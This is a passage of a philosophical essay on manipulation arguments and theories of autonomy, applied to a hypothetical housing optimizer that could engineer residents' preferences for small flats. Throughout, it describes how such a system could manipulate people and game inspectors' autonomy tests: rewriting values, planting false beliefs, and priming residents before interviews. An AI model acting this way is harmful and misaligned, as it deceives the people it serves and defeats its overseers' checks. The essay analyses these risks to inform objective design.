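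An obvious objection is that other people control Plum in the first three cases and nobody does in the fourth. Pereboom answers by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came together by accident. If Plum still seems blameless, human controllers weren't the reason. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his act, which is equally true in Case 4. He concludes that neither the manipulated Plum nor the ordinary one is free in the sense required to deserve blame. Matheson (*In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, 2015) thinks Pereboom could leave out the step about the best explanation, because once Plum seems blameless in a case without controllers, compatibilists have no grounds for blaming him in Case 4. Matheson is a compatibilist himself and hopes someone will find an answer.

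An optimizer falls somewhere between the neuroscientists and the accidental machine, because people built it but may not have planned what it does to a particular resident.

Garnett (2015) asks compatibilists why it should matter who or what controls people, if people can be free even when natural forces control them completely.

Manipulated people may seem blameless even when their actions are not determined. In a variation that De Marco and Cyr adapt from Mele, manipulators give a gentle woman named Paru a killer's values, but the past and the laws of nature leave open whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin, or faint. She kills the first neighbour and still seems blameless. This counts against the idea that manipulated people would regain their freedom if their next action were not fully determined. Similarly, if a housing system has engineered a resident's love of small flats,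 letting her choose among forty floor plans does little for her autonomy.

### The hard line: engineered people can be free

McKenna, also a compatibilist, resists the first premise. He thinks that looking for a difference between manipulation and ordinary causes usually only delays the problem, because whatever condition a compatibilist names, an opponent can rewrite the story so that the victim meets it. To prevent this, the compatibilist would need a principled reason why nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of a free act, and McKenna sees none.

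So he works through Pereboom's series in reverse, starting with Case 4. Plum had a normal childhood in that case. He can feel remorse, gratitude and resentment, and he understands what those feelings mean between people. Someone who hasn't made up her mind about determinism should say it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility. If, as Pereboom insists, neighbouring cases don't differ in any way that matters, she should say the same about Case 3, then Case 2, then Case 1.

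Pereboom replies that an open-minded person should let clear cases settle unclear ones, and that Plum in Case 1 is clearly not responsible. McKenna concedes that this intuition carries some weight, but he thinks real lives should count too. He describes a woman whose early childhood was shaped by a parent's slow death from cancer. She came to believe that nobody should squander life, and she sees her history as a source of her autonomy. Other people change profoundly after a religious conversion or the birth of a child, without having chosen to, and hardly anyone concludes that they aren't free. Pereboom accepts that this counts against his view, although he can still celebrate what such a woman achieves.

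McKenna gives these familiar cases more weight than the ones involving neuroscientists. De Marco and Cyr report that he earlier distrusted judgements about extreme cases because our intuitions developed along with our ordinary practices and become indecisive far from them. He wants only to cast enough doubt on the first premise to stop the argument, and doesn't claim to have shown that Plum is free in Case 1. Harry Frankfurt goes further and holds that people are responsible for acting on a character that a manipulator gave them.

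The dean is still to blame, and some philosophers suspect that anger at manipulators distorts our judgement, so that we excuse the victim because we have found someone else to blame. One way to check is to consider a case without a manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe one in which an electromagnetic storm gives gentle Natalie a killer's values while she sleeps. If she seems as blameless as Sally, anger at a manipulator can't be the reason.

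### The soft line: looking for a difference

Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, rejects the second premise. She asks how Plum and the neuroscientists could both be controlling what he does in Case 1. If Plum's own thoughts still produce his next thoughts, the neuroscientists aren't really interfering, and he may well be responsible. If the neuroscientists produce each thought, his earlier thoughts have no effect on his later ones. He may feel as though he is reasoning, but he isn't an agent, whereas he is one in Case 4.

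Matheson thinks the neuroscientists have another way to manipulate Plum. After starting his reasoning with a first push, they could monitor it and push again only where his own thoughts wouldn't quite produce the next one they want. His thoughts would then still play a causal role. A friend can do something similar by badgering you to go through with a plan you have already agreed to. The first push would interrupt what Plum was thinking, but the sound of a breaking window interrupts people too, and they remain agents. If interference inside the brain still seems special, the neuroscientists could use a drug and inaudible sounds instead. Even as a compatibilist, Matheson can't accept that this Plum is responsible.

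His neuroscientists work much like the hypernudge, which tracks how a resident responds and changes the next page accordingly. Demetriou's difference wouldn't rule out either of them. Demetriou also grants that her reply doesn't apply when manipulators create someone and then leave him alone. It doesn't seem to apply to Beth either, since she does her own thinking once the brainwashers have finished.

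De Marco and Cyr divide most other soft-line replies into two groups. On manipulator-focused views, what matters is how the act is related to the manipulator. On bypassing views, which include Mele's own condition on how people acquire values, what matters is whether the influence bypassed the person's capacities for controlling her mental life. Natalie's case is a problem for manipulator-focused views because a storm isn't a manipulator. Ernie's case is a problem for bypassing views because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. Xiaofei Liu argues that natural-force cases like Natalie's are actually worse for bypassing views. De Marco disagrees in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, concluding that such cases don't give a bypassing theorist a reason to change sides.

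Schlosser's *Manipulation and the zygote argument* proposes a difference that does cover Ernie. A zygote alone can't guarantee an act thirty years later. The act also depends on Ernie's family, friends and accidents at every stage, so Diana has to fit the zygote to everything that will happen to him. No one fits ordinary lives to a plan in this way, even if determinism is true.

Schlosser considers how much of a person's circumstances someone else can arrange before that person is no longer free. In his example, Eduard grew up normally, but Diana then put him in a situation where she knew he would make a promise and break it. Eduard still seems responsible, since the situation only brought out the character he already had. He might be responsible even if Diana arranged every situation of that kind. But if she also arranged all the circumstances that formed him in childhood or transformed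 him later, so that he would act as she planned, Schlosser thinks he would be neither free nor responsible. For cases between these extremes, Schlosser's answer depends on the details.

Stephen Kearns gives a general reason to expect some difference. If manipulation helps make its victims unfree, ordinary people, whom nobody manipulates, differ from them in a way that matters. If it doesn't, there should be equally convincing examples of people who are unfree without being manipulated. Natalie may be one, but a storm that erases someone's values overnight is hardly an ordinary cause. Patrick Todd replies that stories about manipulation may just help people notice what determinism does to everyone. Schlosser answers that if the manipulation isn't what makes Ernie unfree, we should be suspicious of the judgement it provokes. He also imagines a case where Diana's plan fails, and Ernie grows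 up reasonable and self-controlled but does many things she neither planned nor foresaw. Causes still determine all his actions, but someone undecided about determinism may well call him free.

### What each reply does to the score

Suppose an objective gives b points for each resident who chooses her home autonomously, and the housing system can either engineer a love of small flats in residents or leave them alone. If the three positions apply to autonomy as well as responsibility, the points under each are as follows.

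| Position | Engineered resident | Resident left alone | Autonomy points lost by engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard line | b | b | 0 |
| Pereboom's view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft line | 0, if the engineering has the feature it names | b | b |

On the hard line, engineered residents can satisfy the autonomy item, so the item gives the system no reason to leave residents alone. McKenna's more cautious version has the same result. If it is equally uncertain whether the engineered resident and the one left alone are autonomous, both get the same expected credit. On Pereboom's view nobody satisfies the item, so it can't favour residents whom the system has left alone. In both rows, the difference is zero however large b is, so the system chooses the cheaper plan.

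Only a soft line gives the system a reason not to engineer residents, but the designers don't need to be certain that a soft line is correct. If they give a 30% chance to a soft line that covers the engineering and divide the rest between the other two positions, the system loses 0.3b on average by engineering a resident.

De Marco and Cyr describe intermediate proposals, on which a manipulated person is responsible, but less so than someone who acquired the same values normally. If engineering reduced autonomy in the same way, the system would lose points for it. Todd, however, has used the idea of reduced responsibility to argue against compatibilists. If Ernie deserves less blame because of how he came to be, and he doesn't differ in any relevant way from other people in a deterministic world, they all deserve less blame. The same reasoning about autonomy would lower everyone's credit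 equally, and the difference between engineered people and others would again be zero.

So defenders of the soft line have to state how a manipulated person differs from an ordinary one. In the philosophical debate, opponents respond to each new condition by revising the story until the victim meets it. An optimizer is dangerous here because it gains from any form of engineering that the condition allows, so it would search for such cases too. If the objective forbids producing people's thoughts from moment to moment, the system can change their values once and stop. If it forbids bypassing the capacities of adults, the system can start with children.

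An optimizer has to carry out the manipulation that philosophers only have to imagine in a counterexample. Diana needs complete knowledge of her universe, and some philosophers doubt that even determinism would allow perfect prediction. A condition might protect residents quite well if getting around it took Diana's precision, but the housing system needs less, since it can fail with one resident in ten and still fill most of its flats.

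### From blame to autonomy

The table assumes that anyone who is responsible for an action is also autonomous. John Martin Fischer argues that responsibility doesn't require autonomy. According to De Marco and Cyr, he thinks our intuitions about manipulated people track their loss of autonomy. If he is right, Sally can be responsible for killing her neighbour and still lack autonomy. The hard line would then be correct about responsibility, but the system could still fail to earn credit on the autonomy item for residents like her.

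1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) includes a short version of Beth's story in which someone secretly brainwashes her to care more about studying. According to the article, this appears to undermine her autonomy, though some may disagree. People don't usually blame anyone for studying, so this judgement is easier to separate from blame than the one about Sally.

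Pereboom's view also needs an extra argument before it applies to autonomy. He asks whether people deserve blame or praise simply for acting as they did, and a high standard is reasonable there because blame can hurt people. The autonomy item instead gives credit because running one's own life is supposed to be good for a person. Hooker's more autonomous life can still seem better than the less autonomous one even if earlier causes determined both. Someone could therefore agree with Pereboom about blame and still give residents credit for choosing their own homes. Kane's complaint about Walden Two is harder to set aside, because it concerns whose purposes people live by. If autonomy requires people to be the original creators of their purposes, determinism threatens it directly.

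The hard line doesn't automatically apply here either. The woman who learned from her parent's illness not to waste her life is a good example of autonomy with a painful history, but nobody arranged that history to make her useful, a difference from manipulation that McKenna himself points out. Her case shows that a person can govern herself by values she didn't choose, which leaves open whether she could do so if someone had chosen them for her.

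### Slower and milder changes

Unlike Sally, who loses her character in one night, a resident who gradually warms to small flats keeps nearly all of her values. Manipulation on that scale may not undermine responsibility. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses Mele's example of Carl, who has committed himself to six months without snacks but has a few medium-strength desires for a snack each day. A manipulator gets him to give in to one, and Mele thinks Carl is still responsible for eating the snack. Everyday influences may often bypass people's capacities too, and bypassing theorists don't have to say that each one removes responsibility. By the same reasoning, implanting a mild fondness for small flats might leave a resident's autonomy intact.

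Some of the classic cases are gradual, however. Conditioning in Walden Two begins in childhood, and Plum's training in Case 3 comes only from parents and neighbours. Mele and McKenna disagree about how to understand gradual change in real life. Mele thinks that when people remain free through a great change, such as a conversion, they have been able to accept or reject it. McKenna thinks that such changes often bypass that ability completely, and that we still regard the people who undergo them as free.

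By Mele's standard, the housing system's campaign is better than brainwashing. The resident can turn off the programmes about lovely small flats, or notice that her tastes are shifting and object. But a system that predicts her reactions can leave out whatever she would reject. Suppose it makes a hundred small changes, each of which she would accept, though she would have refused all of them at once. She can refuse each change, but the system chose it because it predicted she wouldn't. Being able to refuse protects her only if she can see where the changes are leading.

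### People who don't exist yet

Designing future people also raises the question of whether anyone exists to be wronged. Diana didn't override Ernie's values or bypass his judgement, because he had neither. Mele doesn't call this manipulation, since he thinks one can manipulate only someone who already exists. Kearns and Todd think Ernie is manipulated in a sense, because Diana programmed him to follow her plan. Schlosser considers the label unimportant, since it doesn't settle whether Ernie is free.

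It is also hard to show that Diana harmed Ernie. If she had assembled a different zygote, someone else would have been born, and Ernie may be glad to be alive. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. But Ernie could complain that she created him as a tool, whether or not she harmed him. David Alm argues that manipulated people, unlike people determined by ordinary causes, have a reason to resent what someone did to them. Ernie could resent Diana's purpose in making him without wishing that she hadn't made him. This would be a reason to think she wronged him, even though on a bypassing view there is nothing wrong with how he acquired his values.

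The housing system could, instead of designing embryos, choose the schools, stories and playgrounds of today's five-year-olds and wait twenty-five years for them to apply for homes. These children already exist, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise, and the system could make their lives worse than they would otherwise have been. But a five-year-old has few settled values and little ability to assess the ones adults give her, so a rule against bypassing that ability would protect her much less than it protects an adult.

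Schlosser's reply to the zygote argument suggests looking at how much of a childhood one planner arranges, and whether it does so to produce a particular choice. Parents, teachers and friends usually want different things for a child, and much of what happens to her is unplanned. An optimizer that controlled the schools and television as well as the housing could arrange far more of her childhood. If it could wait a generation, it could shape what she wants as an adult and wouldn't need to change her mother's love of gardens.

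## Testing the person's present state of mind

An inspector who meets an adult resident can't easily find out what she watched when she was five, because there may be no record, or the only one may belong to the system. But he can interview her today, so designers have a practical reason to want a test of autonomy based only on a person's present mind and circumstances. Philosophers have proposed several such tests for other reasons, and most are harder to pass than the naive autonomy item.

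### Wanting to be moved by a desire

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) distinguishes first-order desires to do something, such as take a drug or rent a flat, from second-order desires to have or be rid of a first-order desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand it, while making sure that it never leads him to take the drug. Frankfurt is more interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act.

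Frankfurt compares addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he gives in, a desire of his own moves him against his will. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes the drug freely, although he couldn't have resisted it, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him.

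On this structural account of autonomy, a choice is a person's own if it comes from a desire she wants to act on. The account explains how someone can be controlled by her own desires, without restricting what she can want. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar theory in the 1970s, wanted to identify the decisions that deserve protection from paternalism. A decision rooted in someone's own values deserves that protection even if other people would have chosen differently.

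In the housing example, the account would rule out a crude intervention. If the system gives a resident a craving for a small flat and she wishes she didn't have it, she is like the unwilling addict, and her signing the lease doesn't count toward the autonomy requirement. To meet the requirement, the system also has to change her second-order desires. It could fill her evenings with stories about admirable people who live simply and are a little embarrassed by big houses. She begins to wish she were someone who wants a small flat, and later she is pleased to find she has become one. Kane directed his discussion of Walden Two at Frankfurt because the community's members always have the desires they want to have.

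### Values, plans and the regress

Watson (1975) objected in *Free Agency* that second-order desires are just more desires. If a person's desires conflict, adding a second-order one only gives her another competing desire, and she may not care which of them prevails. Frankfurt could say that the second-order desire represents her because she has a third-order desire in its favour, but the third-order desire would then need the same support, and so on without end.

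Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and answered that a decisive commitment to a desire ends it, because the person has decided there is nothing further to ask. Watson thought this arbitrary. In a later essay, Frankfurt explained that a commitment is decisive when someone makes it without reservation and sees no reason to keep deliberating, and that stopping there isn't arbitrary.

That is a fair reply to Watson, but it makes autonomy depend on having no reservations, and a system can remove reservations. Edwina Barvosa-Carter argues that ambivalence is an unavoidable part of many decisions, especially for people of mixed race who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. A resident who loves both her mother's garden and her friends' flats might be torn between them all her life. If the objective gives credit only for wholehearted choices, the system scores higher by making her stop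 loving one of them.

Watson's own account distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath without seeing anything good in doing so. A person's values are, roughly, the principles and ends that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. She acts freely when these values determine what she does. For Watson, the regress never starts, because a person can't step back from all her values at once. She can reject some only by relying on others.

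Watson's account also distinguishes a person's values from attitudes left over from her upbringing. Someone raised to think divorce wicked may still shrink from it even when she sees no justification for staying married. If the housing campaign had left a resident with only vague guilt about large houses, Watson's test would detect it. The inspector would have to avoid testing her while she felt a strong desire, since it can influence what she calls good for as long as it lasts. But if the campaign has changed her values, she can judge the new ones only by other values she has now, and the system may have changed those too.

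For Michael Bratman, a decision is self-governed if it fits the person's long-range plans, which organise her life and connect her later self with her earlier one. If a resident has saved for a house for ten years and signs for a flat after one evening with a persuasive chatbot, her decision will probably fail this test. To get her decision to pass, the system has to start earlier. It could offer a savings scheme that pays out only towards a flat, then help her find a job and a school nearby, so that by the time she signs, her plans require the flat. People who are plainly running their own lives can also fail the test, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy points out, a person can govern herself in the act of abandoning her plans.

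Structural tests check for conflict within a person, so they reward an optimizer for changing people thoroughly. Suppose fifty of a resident's attitudes bear on where she lives. If the system changes five, they will clash with the other forty-five, and a good interviewer may notice. If it changes all fifty so that they fit together, the interviewer will find no conflict, and this global manipulation will earn credit that ordinary manipulation might not. The system might also score better with residents it has engineered than with those it left alone, because most people's attitudes don't fit together perfectly.

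### Frankfurt's defence

Frankfurt accepts that an engineered person can pass his test, and he doesn't think this counts against the test. *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (McKenna, 2012) quotes his answers to critics. If someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that is well integrated with the rest of his mind, Frankfurt says, "it really does not matter how he got to be that way". Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and Frankfurt thinks it is irrelevant to a person's responsibility whether those circumstances were natural forces or somebody's design.

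There are good reasons to take this approach. Suppose that, ten years after moving in, the engineered resident has raised a child in the flat, knows everyone on her staircase and wants to stay. If an official told her that this isn't her own life because of some programmes she once watched, she would be right to feel insulted, and moving her out for the sake of her autonomy would be another imposition. *Carving a Life From Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) discusses the manipulation objection to Frankfurt alongside a Greg Egan story about a man whose preferences come from the profiles of four thousand other people. It would be strange to conclude that this man could never choose anything for himself, since he has no other preferences to choose with.

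Frankfurt's view doesn't excuse the manipulator either. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, he imagines that someone deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. Both may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. Similarly, if either of two switches turns on a light and two people flick them at once, each person is fully responsible for the light going on. An inspector could therefore accept that the resident's love of her flat is her own and still hold the system's owners fully to blame for producing it.

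This helps the inspector more than it helps the designer, who has to decide what to reward before the system has altered anyone. Frankfurt holds that people can be autonomous even if someone else engineered their desires. A designer who agrees with him therefore needs a separate rule against engineering people, and would have to justify that rule on grounds other than how autonomous they are afterwards.

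### Responding to reasons

The willing addict would take the drug whatever reasons there were against it, so on a reasons-responsive account he isn't governing himself, however pleased he is. Russell's *Selective Hard Compatibilism* divides reasons-responsiveness into two abilities. A person must be able to recognise the reasons for and against what she does, and to turn them into choices.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, the best-known defenders of this approach, look for an intelligible pattern in how a person responds to reasons, so that someone who would be put off by a damp wall would also be put off by a worse one. A weaker test, requiring only that some reason would move her, would pass a resident who would refuse a flat at £900 a month but take the same flat at £1,000. Under a stricter test that required people always to be guided by the reasons available, we could never hold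 anyone responsible for ignoring one. Fischer and Ravizza also add a condition about how the person came to own the way she makes decisions, which concerns her past. In *My Way Precis*, Fischer explains that he doesn't want our standing as reasoning, responsible agents to depend on what theoretical physicists find out, and this kind of test gives the same results whether or not determinism is true.

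Responsiveness to reasons is harder to fake than structural harmony, because the resident must still be able to notice reasons against the plan and act on them. A fixed attachment to small flats would fail this test, since she would keep it even if the ceiling leaked and the rent doubled. The system therefore has to keep the ceilings sound and the rents reasonable, which benefits her even if it has manipulated her in other ways.

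However, most versions require only that a person be sensitive to a wide enough range of reasons. Suppose an inspector lists twenty reasons for refusing a flat and passes anyone who would respond to at least sixteen. The system needs to dull only two of the resident's responses, to the lack of a garden and to the lack of space. She would still respond to the other eighteen, so she would pass, and she would respond to more reasons than some residents the system has never influenced.

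The system could also leave all twenty responses unchanged and control which reasons arise. A resident who would leave if her neighbours were noisy never gets noisy neighbours. If she would want a house after visiting a friend who has one, the system houses her friends in flats. Her abilities are intact, but she has no occasion to use them against the plan. A test of general ability also overlooks what she has reason to expect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and causes an explosion he had no reason to expect. He is a responsible agent in general, but it is doubtful whether he is to blame. Likewise, the resident may not know that her signature counts towards a quota that will close the last street of houses.

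The system could instead plant a false premise and let her reason well from it. If she comes to believe that the ground under the city's houses is sinking, it is sensible for her to choose a flat. Whether she passes the test depends on which of two accounts the designer has adopted. Some philosophers require only responsiveness to reasoning, meaning that a person can assess her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires and adjust them. She meets that standard. Others require responsiveness to the reasons there actually are, and the ground isn't actually sinking. An inspector who knows the geology could fail her on that account, but this stricter standard may demand too much. Othello is badly out of touch with his reasons when he kills Desdemona, yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues, he is still the author of what he does.

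A planted value is harder to detect than a planted belief, because a survey of the ground can't disprove it. If a person's reasons depend on what she wants, a resident who has lost her love of gardens no longer has that reason to prefer a house, so she isn't ignoring a reason she has. A designer can say she is missing something only by holding that a garden is worth having whether or not she wants one, and then someone has to list what is worth having.

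### Sanity and self-worth

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, accepts that some values are mistaken and that this can affect a person's standing as an agent. Her example is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. He follows his father around from childhood, takes him as a model, and grows up to send people to prison, torture or death on a whim. On reflection, JoJo wants to be this sort of person. His actions come from his deepest values, so he passes the structural tests. Wolf still doubts that he is responsible, because it isn't clear that anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

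Wolf thinks JoJo isn't responsible because he isn't sane, in a special sense of sanity that includes being able to tell right from wrong and to appreciate the world for what it is. The reason can't be that he didn't create his own character, because nobody does. We can't help having the values we grew up with either, but if they allow us to see what matters, we are sane in her sense.

Many people don't share her judgement about JoJo. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, gave students at an American university different versions of the story and asked how blameworthy he was on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "somewhat". The average answer was 5.8 when the story left out his terrible childhood, and 4.77 when it described his childhood and added that the country was cut off from the outside world. The lower average was still above "somewhat".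 The survey didn't ask about autonomy, though, and someone could blame JoJo while doubting that he had ever governed himself.

Wolf's condition would stop an optimizer from raising people like JoJo, but it does little in the housing case, because loving a small flat isn't a moral defect. The system could strengthen residents' moral understanding by teaching them, truthfully, that small homes leave more land and fuel for other people. They would then pass the sanity test and want the flats even more.

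Paul Benson's condition concerns how a person regards herself. In a 1994 essay, he adapts the film *Gaslight*, in which a man tricks his wife into believing that she is losing her mind. Benson replaces the trickster with a well-meaning doctor who, like other doctors of the time, mistakes her passions and lively imagination for illness. She believes him and stops trusting her own judgement. Benson concludes that to act freely, a person must regard herself as worthy to act, which requires some self-trust and self-respect. This condition would rule out a housing system that made residents doubt their taste until they left the decision to it. But the system can also produce self-trust. It could praise each resident's judgement every time her choices moved a little closer to the flat, and she would then sign with more confidence than a shy neighbour it had left alone.

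### Oppressive norms and social position

Natalie Stoljar limits the content that autonomous preferences can have. In 2000 she discussed interviews with women at an abortion clinic who had taken risks with contraception. Some had reasoned that planning for sex would mean admitting to being the kind of woman who expects it. They had weighed costs and benefits, and could pass many procedural tests. Stoljar argued that their choices still weren't autonomous, because they relied on oppressive and false norms about how women should behave. Her test would exclude a resident who takes a small flat because she has learned that people like her don't deserve more space. An optimizer can get around this by basing her love of small flats on a respectable norm, such as thrift or good company, so that the content of her beliefs isn't oppressive.

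Marina Oshana's test is the hardest to pass by changing minds, because she treats autonomy as partly a matter of a person's position among other people. In one of her examples, a doctor living under the Taliban willingly gives up her career and independence for a life of obedience. Oshana denies that the doctor is autonomous, even if she chose this life after careful thought, because others now have authority over how she lives. For Oshana, an autonomous person must actually be able to direct her own affairs, with real options and some security against people who might want to take control. This requires more than Raz's adequate range of options, which a generous master could provide.

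A television programme can't give residents this kind of standing. The system would have to give each resident an income she could live on if she refused its offers, and powers it couldn't take back. Nobody in the city meets Oshana's condition, or Pettit's condition of non-domination, while the system's control over housing is unchecked, so Oshana's condition gives the system no reason to leave residents' tastes alone. If the system does share power, residents who already love small flats can still vote for more of them.

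### Who decides which choices count

Critics such as John Christman and Uma Narayan think that accounts of this kind make the requirements for autonomy too strict. Writing such an account into an objective is dangerous because whoever specifies the right values or social position decides in advance which choices count as people's own. A designer who is sure that compact living is sensible might treat someone's stubborn wish for a garden as a failure to appreciate the world as it is.

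People who fail the test can also lose their protection against paternalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who allow paternalism at all generally restrict it to decisions that aren't autonomous. Suppose the housing system must respect autonomous refusals and may override the rest. If 30% of residents refuse a flat and a demanding test classes two-thirds of them as non-autonomous, the system can overrule 20% of residents and must respect the refusals of only 10%. It would then gain by making the people who refuse look confused, submissive or morally blind.

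Defenders of these accounts can reply that procedural tests aren't neutral either. Any test that requires good reasoning relies on standards of reasoning, which a person may reject or misapply, so under these tests too she can be wrong about whether she governs herself. Defenders can add that when they say a woman lacks autonomy, they are criticising what others have done to her and describing what justice would give her. It doesn't follow that anybody may take over her decisions. Oshana's condition doesn't target any particular choice, since the doctor could live in exactly the same way and keep her independence.

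This reply is convincing about arguments between people over oppression. In a system's objective, however, "she lacks autonomy" has only the consequences the designer gives it. He could use a demanding standard to decide what the system owes people and a lenient one to decide whose refusals it must accept. The doctor could then refuse a flat as effectively as anyone else, and the system would still lose points for her lack of independence. But the designer would still decide which values and social conditions are acceptable.

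### What an identical twin would show

History can matter even to someone who accepts a present-state test. McKenna imagines two equally drunk drivers, one who chose to drink and one who was force-fed two bottles of tequila. Only the first is responsible for crashing, because of what he did while sober. Similarly, a resident in the sixth year of a lease she can't break may still be living by her own decision to sign it. McKenna thinks everyone should accept this much, and that the real dispute is about choices that don't get their freedom from an earlier choice, such as signing the lease.

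For those choices, present-state tests treat autonomy as a property like weight, which doesn't depend on how an object was made. McKenna contrasts this with being a sunburn. Two burns may look exactly alike, but only one caused by the sun is a sunburn. If two residents have identical minds and circumstances, every present-state test gives the same result for both, as it would for Ann and a Beth whom the brainwashers had made exactly like her. This holds even if one resident tried a cottage, a terrace and a shared house before deciding that she liked small flats best, and the other never wanted a small flat until the system had spent ten years shaping her preferences.

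## Testing where a preference came from

An inspector can tell those two residents apart only by finding out how each came to like small flats. Philosophers who hold historical accounts of autonomy have proposed several conditions he could apply. Suppose he has to judge three women who all love small flats, approve of loving them, and can give sensible reasons.

- Vera wanted a house with a garden for twenty years. One night, while she slept, the housing system used some future device to erase that wish and install a love of small flats.
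- Hana wanted a garden too. For ten years, an assistant on her phone, run by the housing system, chatted with her about homes. It told her nothing false. She thought about what she heard and changed her mind a little at a time.
- Lucia has never wanted anything else. From her birth onwards, the system chose her nursery, her stories and her neighbours so that at twenty-five she would want a small flat.

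It is hard to believe that Vera governs herself when she signs a lease the next morning. Hana and Lucia are less obvious.

### Independent reflection

Gerald Dworkin, whose theory resembled Frankfurt's, added a requirement he called procedural independence. A person must approve of her desires and reach that approval without others subverting her ability to reflect, for example by manipulating her, deceiving her or withholding relevant information. *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (Hyun, 1999) similarly requires authentic values to have a causal history free of coercion and manipulation, because indoctrination can also produce higher-order desires.

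Vera clearly fails Dworkin's condition. Hana may fail it if the assistant never told her who ran it and why, though the system could fix that by telling her honestly in one sentence a year. With Lucia, the inspector has to decide whether her upbringing subverted her powers of reflection or gave them to her. Dworkin recognised that someone would have to separate the influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them, and a designer who copies his condition into an objective still has to do this.

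### What she would have resisted

John Christman proposed a more definite test in 1991. As Mele reports in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if

1. she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention,
2. her lack of resistance doesn't come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and
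3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Vera was asleep, so her case depends on what she would have done if she had watched the device work on her love of gardens. She would have fought it, so she fails the test. Hana passes because she paid attention throughout and never objected. She might have objected at the start if someone had shown her the woman she would become, but the test doesn't specify whether to judge the process step by step or as a whole.

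Lucia's case is stranger because an infant can't watch her own tastes forming, so the inspector has to imagine a Lucia who could. If he imagines a baby with an adult's mind, he has to decide which values that adult would hold. If he uses the real Lucia at twenty-five, she judges her upbringing by the tastes it gave her and finds nothing to resist.

Few people observe how their tastes develop, so the inspector will usually need an estimate of whether someone would have resisted the process if they had seen it. The housing system may be best placed to supply this estimate because it has years of data on how each resident reacts, but it also benefits from finding that residents wouldn't have resisted. Even if its estimates are always honest, it can use them to choose its methods. Suppose it has six campaigns for small flats, each of which 30% of residents wouldn't resist even if they saw exactly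 how it worked on them, and these groups overlap only by chance. Then 88% of residents have at least one campaign they wouldn't resist. If the system matches each of them to such a campaign, they can all come to love small flats and pass the first condition.

Before a campaign starts, officials could run an independent experiment in which they pick some residents by lot, explain the whole plan to them, and count how many object. If 60% do, the system's claim that hardly anyone else would have objected wouldn't be credible. But the experiment only estimates how many people would have objected, not which ones. It also works only if the system can't identify the residents the officials picked, because otherwise it could prepare them for the explanation.

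### Keeping a preference

Mele objected that a person can lose control of a desire that started well. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) discusses Mele's example of an addiction specialist who decides, after careful thought, to make herself a heroin addict to study addiction from the inside. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to stop, but she can't. Because she approved of how the desire developed, it is still autonomous by Christman's 1991 test. Mele therefore suggested also requiring that a person be able to get rid of a desire if she rationally judges that she should.

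Weimer thinks this is still too weak. He imagines another experimenter who has the willpower to quit, but whose addiction keeps her from ever considering whether she should. On his view, a person must be able to recognise when unexpected evidence calls for a change and then make it, but she needn't be able to drop any value at will. Martin Luther supposedly said he could do no other than stand by his beliefs, and few people would conclude that the beliefs weren't his own. But suppose Luther had learned the night before that a rebellious translator had inserted the Bible passages he relied on, and he had been unable to take the evidence seriously. Weimer thinks we might then begin to doubt that he was in control of his beliefs.

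Even an optimizer that wins people over fairly has reason to keep them from reconsidering. Once a resident has come to like flats for good reasons, reconsidering can only move her away from the planned option. A test that looks only at how her preference began wouldn't detect any effort to keep her from changing her mind.

### What she would disown

Christman later revised his account. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) sets out and criticises the 2009 version, which applies to the values and commitments that organise a person's life. The person must be competent to act on such a value and able to reflect on it critically. It must also be true that she would not be alienated from the value if she reflected on it at length, in varied conditions, and with accurate knowledge of how she came to have it. She would be alienated if she felt and judged that the value had no place in an acceptable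 story of her life. Nothing may distort this reflection.

An inspector can come close to this test by giving Hana a full account of the last ten years, arranging for her to spend several months without the assistant, and then talking to her on good days and bad ones, alone and with friends. This goes further than the disclosure letter that Colburn's view suggested, because it gives her time and distance as well as information.

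The optimizer can prepare for this test too. In the tenth year, the assistant could tell Hana cheerful stories about people who discover that a computer found them the perfect home. When the inspector tells her the truth, she would already have a way to see it as acceptable.

Vera's result depends on how much the device changed her. If it changed only her taste in homes, she will probably be horrified and fail. If it also stopped her caring where her tastes came from, she may be indifferent and pass. Weimer argues that the test has this weakness because a person's present mind determines how she would respond. The test therefore can't distinguish Vera from a twin with the same mind and an ordinary history.

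Christman could reply that Vera's indifference distorts her reflection, so she fails the test after all. This is plausible, but the inspector can support it only by looking at where the indifference came from. He would then need a test for that history, and another for the standards Vera uses to assess it.

Quante has a different complaint, that Christman's test excludes too little. Christman counts only deep alienation against autonomy, because everyone has some inner conflict and he doesn't want to require wholehearted approval. Quante thinks this may exclude only people so divided that they can't present a minimally settled sense of themselves to others. If Hana feels a bit cheated when she learns who ran the assistant but still likes her flat, she easily passes the test.

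### Values that bypassed her judgement

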